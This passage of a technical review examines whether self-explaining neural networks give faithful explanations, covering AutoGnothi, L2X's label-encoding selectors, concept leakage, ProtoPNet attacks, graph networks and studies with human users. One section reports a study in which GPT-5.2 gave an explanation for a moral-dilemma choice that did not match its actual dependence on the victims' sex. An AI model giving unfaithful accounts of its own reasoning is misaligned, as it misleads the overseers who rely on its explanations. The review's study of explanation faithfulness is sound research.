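An explainer can reach a low loss without making the network easier to understand, because the loss only measures how closely the explainer's outputs match their targets. Papers often claim more than a close match. *Gnothi Seauton* describes AutoGnothi as giving black-box models "theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability", and researchers call many similar models "interpretable by design".

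Some models can be called interpretable. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) separates post-hoc methods from model-based interpretability, which comes from restricting the model itself. It uses the terms sparsity, modularity and simulatability. A sparse model has few active parts, a modular model has parts that make sense separately, and a simulatable model is one a person can work through by hand. A scoring sheet that adds two points for horns and one for hooves is all three. A ViT with 86 million weights is not simulatable, even with an explanation head.

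With parallel heads, the explanation can change while the predictions stay the same, so nothing in the design makes it true. Even a head that recovers something real from the features can mislead. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states this formally: a readout can recover a property M from a network's features although, for all values m₁ and m₂,

$$P\big(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)\big) = P\big(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2)\big)$$

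Here f(O) is the classifier's output for the input O, and "do" means that someone sets M from outside. In the earlier farm example, a layer stored one number for brightness and one for the animal. An explanation head, or a side network on a frozen backbone, could recover the brightness perfectly even if changing that number never changed the predicted animal.

When a network computes its prediction from the explanation, a user knows that the listed contributions add up to the score. But a contribution labelled "horns" or "top left patch" may contain information from elsewhere, so all three ways of connecting the outputs need testing.

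### Tests on the model itself

Yoshikawa and colleagues tested CLIP classifiers whose explanations came from the ImageNet explainability vector. They hid patches in order of attribution and recorded the same model's probability for its predicted class. In addition to insertion and deletion, they used two fidelity scores, which average the drop in probability after hiding the top or bottom 10% to 50% of patches. If the attribution is good, the probability drops a lot when the top patches are hidden and only a little when the bottom patches are hidden.

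The table shows the results for photographs of house numbers. KernelSHAP used 500 samples per image.

| Attribution | Insertion | Deletion | Fall, top patches hidden | Fall, bottom patches hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanation | 0.727 | 0.323 | 0.710 | 0.032 |
| KernelSHAP on the same model | 0.657 | 0.399 | 0.545 | 0.040 |
| KernelSHAP on the classifier without the vector | 0.683 | 0.380 | 0.582 | 0.039 |
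| Random | 0.481 | 0.598 | 0.190 | 0.185 |

Across ten datasets and four scores, the model's own explanation beat the random attribution in all 40 comparisons. It matched or beat KernelSHAP on the same model in 36 of them. The four exceptions were on textures and on two sets of satellite and aerial images.

The first result means that the highlighted patches affect the model's output more than arbitrary patches do. The second is limited evidence of accuracy because KernelSHAP's rankings are noisy at 500 samples. A trained explainer can average out such noise, so it can beat KernelSHAP without being close to the exact Shapley values.

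An attribution can also do well on these tests while describing a slightly different model. In the third row of the table, KernelSHAP attributions for the classifier without the vector scored better than those for the tested model itself in 22 of the 40 comparisons, with one tie. The two classifiers may rely on much the same patches, or the scores may be too coarse to tell them apart.

The researchers also kept only images that the model classified correctly. This ensures that the attribution for the true class is also the attribution for the predicted class, but it excludes the model's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained.

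### What the shuffled explanations show

When the explanation maps are shuffled, a picture gives no information about the map it is paired with, so the explanation loss is lowest when the network produces the same map, shaped like the average of all the maps, for every picture. This could explain why the vector trained on shuffled maps recovered 96% of the gain in rank correlation.

Photographers tend to put objects near the middle, so this average map is probably high in the centre and low at the edges. That alone would put many patches of a centred traffic sign in roughly the right order, so rank correlation is poor evidence that an explanation responds to the particular picture.

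Identifying the top patch requires a more exact location, and the shuffled vector recovered only 57% of the gain on this measure. On car photographs, the vector trained on correct maps matched KernelSHAP's top patch in 16.9% of images, and the shuffled one matched it in 6.2%. The correct maps gave the better result on all ten datasets except handwritten digits, but the comparison relies on a single retraining with one random shuffle.

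In another experiment, Yoshikawa and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and an item of clothing at random positions on a blank canvas, so that a central position could no longer help. They trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the clothing, then added the same explainability vector to both.

| | Digit classifier | Clothing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top patches on the digit | 56.8% | 8.3% |
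| Top patches on the clothing | 42.5% | 91.6% |
| Top patches on its own object, without the vector | 1.0% | 4.6% |

By chance, 15.2% of the patches would fall on the digit and 22.2% on the clothing. The explanations clearly depend on the classifier's task, since the pictures and the vector were the same for both. But part of the effect comes from both classifiers now avoiding the blank background. If the top patches were spread evenly over the two objects, about 41% would fall on the digit, so the digit classifier's 56.8% is only a moderate preference. The clothing may also affect how that classifier classifies the digit, in which case highlighting the clothing would be correct.

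The faithfulness tests would be more convincing with the shuffled vector as a baseline, because random attributions don't favour the middle of the picture and so are easier to beat. Yoshikawa and colleagues warn that plausible maps can lead users to trust a model too much, particularly since part of the effect doesn't depend on the content of the training maps.

### Which model the explanation describes

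*Gnothi Seauton* calculates insertion and deletion scores with a surrogate, which handles hidden patches better than the original classifier does. Yoshikawa and colleagues scored the classifier itself and replaced hidden patches with zeros, so the classifier's odd responses to blank patches may have affected their results.

The disadvantage of a surrogate is that it can behave differently from the original. On the Yelp reviews, the original classifier was 90.1% accurate on complete texts, while AutoGnothi's surrogate was 92.8% accurate on partly hidden ones. If both figures come from the same reviews, the two gave different answers on at least 2.7% of them. On the image datasets, their accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, but two networks with equal accuracy can still use different patches. Reporting scores from both networks would show whether the choice between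 them matters.

*Gnothi Seauton* objects that retraining a model leaves it unclear which model is being explained. AutoGnothi leaves the classifier unchanged, but its explainer learns the Shapley values of a surrogate, a different function that imitates the classifier. This weakens the objection, because AutoGnothi's users also get explanations of a different model from the one that makes the predictions.

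The objection still matters when the original classifier has to stay in use, for example because a regulator has certified it. Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend external explainers in that case. If the retrained network replaces the old one, the objection doesn't matter, because users need an explanation of the new network. They may still want to know how often its answers differ from the old one's. The car classifier's drop in accuracy after adding the explainability vector means that at least 2.7% of its answers changed, and probably more.

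### Selectors that encode the label

A network's explanations can also determine its prediction without explaining anything. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied models in which a selector chooses part of the input and a predictor classifies from that part alone, as in rationale extraction for text. One such model, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

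One pixel gives almost no evidence of which digit an image shows, so the information must come from which pixel the selector chose. The selector receives the whole image and can classify it before choosing a pixel. It might choose one pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. Joint training would then teach the predictor this code. The researchers proved that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one feature.

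To detect the code, they trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with pixels removed at random. Random removal is unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X can't learn the code. Retraining a classifier on the selected pixels, a common alternative, wouldn't detect the code because the new classifier would learn it too.

Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor the same way as EVAL-X and trains the selector to choose pixels that help this predictor. BASE-X, a control, resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. A classifier that used every pixel was 97.8% accurate.

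| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An evaluator that answered "1" for every test digit would also score about 11.4%, so L2X's pixels were useless without the code. EVAL-X may also have handled them badly because it trained on pictures with about half their pixels and almost never on one with a single pixel. But that can't justify L2X's explanations, because no single pixel could identify digits as accurately as L2X did. On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing would score about 50% because the two classes were about equal in size.

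Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features are relevant. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines which scan a doctor should look at next. A selector can choose the heart scan after an abnormal test and the chest X-ray after a normal one. The choice of scan then gives the predictor the test result, even though the explanation never includes the test. In artificial data with such a feature, REAL-X selected it every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

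AutoGnothi avoids this problem because its surrogate trains on random sets of patches and never on the explainer's choices. Fan and colleagues' Shapley loss also relies on random sets. In text models, a shared backbone reduced similar codes, such as a hyphen standing for a negative review, but didn't eliminate them.

EVAL-X can show that the selected words are real evidence for a label, but the model may have reached the label using other words. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), researchers built explanations to encode a model's predicted label. One method selected words statistically associated with that label and used no other information about the model. EVAL-X failed to detect these explanations at every length from 10 to 100 words or word fragments.

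### Concepts and prototypes with unintended meanings

Concept bottlenecks can have a similar problem, called concept leakage. Suppose a model computes the label from concepts such as "has horns", and scores this concept at 0.9 for goats and 0.8 for cows. A user would read both scores as "yes", but the label predictor can tell the animals apart by checking whether the score is above 0.85. The score then carries information that the concept's name doesn't suggest.

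Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Both concepts should be "no" for any other digit, but predictions from the concept values still had an accuracy well above chance on those digits.

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. But rounding can reduce accuracy when the listed concepts leave out information the task requires. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues therefore combined rounded concepts with a separate channel for the missing information. Steerling-8B's remainder has a similar purpose. The extra channel is no easier to understand, but users can measure how much of the prediction passes through it.

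Rounding also can't rule out leakage completely. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a jointly trained model could use unlikely combinations to encode other information. Training the concepts on human labels makes this harder.

Prototypes fail in a different way, because ProtoPNet measures resemblance between internal features. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that small, almost invisible changes to an image could make ProtoPNet match the prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly. They also found that image compression, which people hardly notice, could strongly affect the similarity scores.

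Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed two remedies. In 2021, they altered a picture's colour, texture, shape and other properties one at a time and measured how much its similarity to a prototype changed. The result could be added to an explanation, for example to show that a match depends mainly on colour. In 2023, they trained a new model, PIP-Net, to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of a picture. This should make prototypes less likely to depend on details people ignore, at least for the kinds of alteration used in training.

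### Self-explaining graph networks

Graph networks classify objects made of connected parts, such as molecules, where atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. Self-explaining versions select part of the graph as the explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that these explanations can be ambiguous and unfaithful.

An explanation can be ambiguous because classifiers with different rules can share it. Suppose one classifier answers "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" if every node has an edge. A single edge with its two nodes is enough for a "yes" from both, so it could be the explanation for either. But adding an unconnected node would change only the second classifier's answer.

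The paper proposes passing part of the prediction to simple, readable rules instead of always demanding a fully faithful explanation. When a rule concerns every node, a fully faithful explanation can be the whole graph, and checking it involves the model's output on all possible subgraphs. A graph with 50 edges has about 10¹⁵ subsets of edges. A simple rule can count the red nodes, for example, without highlighting any particular structure. The selected subgraph can then mainly show patterns that depend on the connections.

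*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) examines a different failure, in which a model's explanation changes when the model is rerun on the subgraph it selected. If that subgraph contains the evidence, the explanation should stay the same. The test compares the edge weights from the two runs, for example by their average absolute difference, and existing self-explaining graph networks often fail it. On datasets with human-marked explanations, the important edges stay fairly stable and most changes occur in the unimportant ones.

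Researchers have tried training these networks for consistency to see whether the explanations improve. Consistency can't be the only goal, because a network that gave every edge the same weight would be perfectly consistent. Unimportant edges are also unstable, which suggests that small differences near the bottom of a ranking mean little.

### Whether explanations help to predict the model

If an explanation is useful, someone who has it should be better at predicting what the model will do. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four and L2X 3.57. This tested whether the explanations were plausible, but the radiologists didn't predict the model's answers.

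In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, or how it would change after an edit to the input. They used text and tables of data. Most kinds of explanation gave no clear benefit. A self-explaining prototype model helped participants predict the effect of edits, and LIME, a post-hoc method, helped with tables. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

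In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 people explanations of image classifiers' predictions, including explanations from the self-explaining models BagNet and ProtoPNet. Participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When asked to use the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they succeeded only about 40% of the time. Their judgements of which image patches looked alike also differed from the prototype models' output.

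Language models explain themselves in sentences, and there is better evidence that these explanations carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have newer successors. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

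$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and NSG is 30%.

Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and predictions improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average benefit ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models don't always repeat their own answers. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

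Some explanations were harmful. In about 6% to 15% of cases, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after receiving the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the replacements produced about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that any capable model might offer for the answer. The rest is evidence of some knowledge specific to the model. Reasoning models could have gained this knowledge from their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce any, and their own explanations still had an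 advantage of 1.7 points.

The comparison excluded models from the same family, so a closely related model might do just as well as the model itself, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues on explaining internal features. The predictors were language models, so it remains unclear how much people would gain.

### Where a network looks and what it computes

Even exact attributions leave out a lot. In the earlier two-patch picture, the classifier gave "cow" a probability of 0.4 with only patch A visible, 0.2 with only patch B and 0.9 with both. A second classifier might give 0.55, 0.35 and 0.9 for the same three cases. The Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.35 for both classifiers. But if a fence hid patch B, the first classifier's probability would fall to 0.4 and the second's only to 0.55, because the first relies on the combination of patches and the second doesn't.

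Knowing the output for every set of patches would settle that difference, but it wouldn't show how the network gets from pixels to "cow". If patch A contains both the cow's horns and a yellow ear tag, one classifier might recognise the horns and another the tag, and both maps would highlight patch A. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of its field as finding out how a network computes useful answers from its internal representations. Attribution methods aren't designed to do this. The experiments on layers and attention heads go some way towards it, but they mainly show where the computation happens, not how it works.

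Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop ProtoPNet, similarly argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an image map shows which part of a picture a network uses but not how it uses it. Her example was a photograph of a husky for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the original. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. For criminal risk scores, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as a commercial scoring system.

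*Gnothi Seauton* cites Rudin when it argues that post-hoc explanations alone are not ideal for high-stakes decisions, which need immediate and reliable interpretability. AutoGnothi provides explanations immediately, but its side network is still a second model, and Rudin objects to relying on a second model to explain the first. By Rudin's standard, most of the self-explaining networks with parallel heads are black boxes too.

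The standard is harder to meet with images than with tables, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. BagNet comes close, since each of its scores depends on one small region, but it is much less accurate than an ordinary network. The similarly restricted chest X-ray model of Wienholt and colleagues lost almost no accuracy, which supports Rudin's view that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But an ordinary deep network still computes each region's score in their model, so a doctor learns which region contributed but not why.

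Faithfulness is also less all-or-nothing than Rudin's argument suggests. A Shapley value is a summary, which can be exactly right without replacing the model. An accurate summary may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the grass, but a person contesting a decision may need the actual rule.

A readable rule doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices using a linear model. Those who could see the workings of a two-input model were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its predictions when those were good, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.
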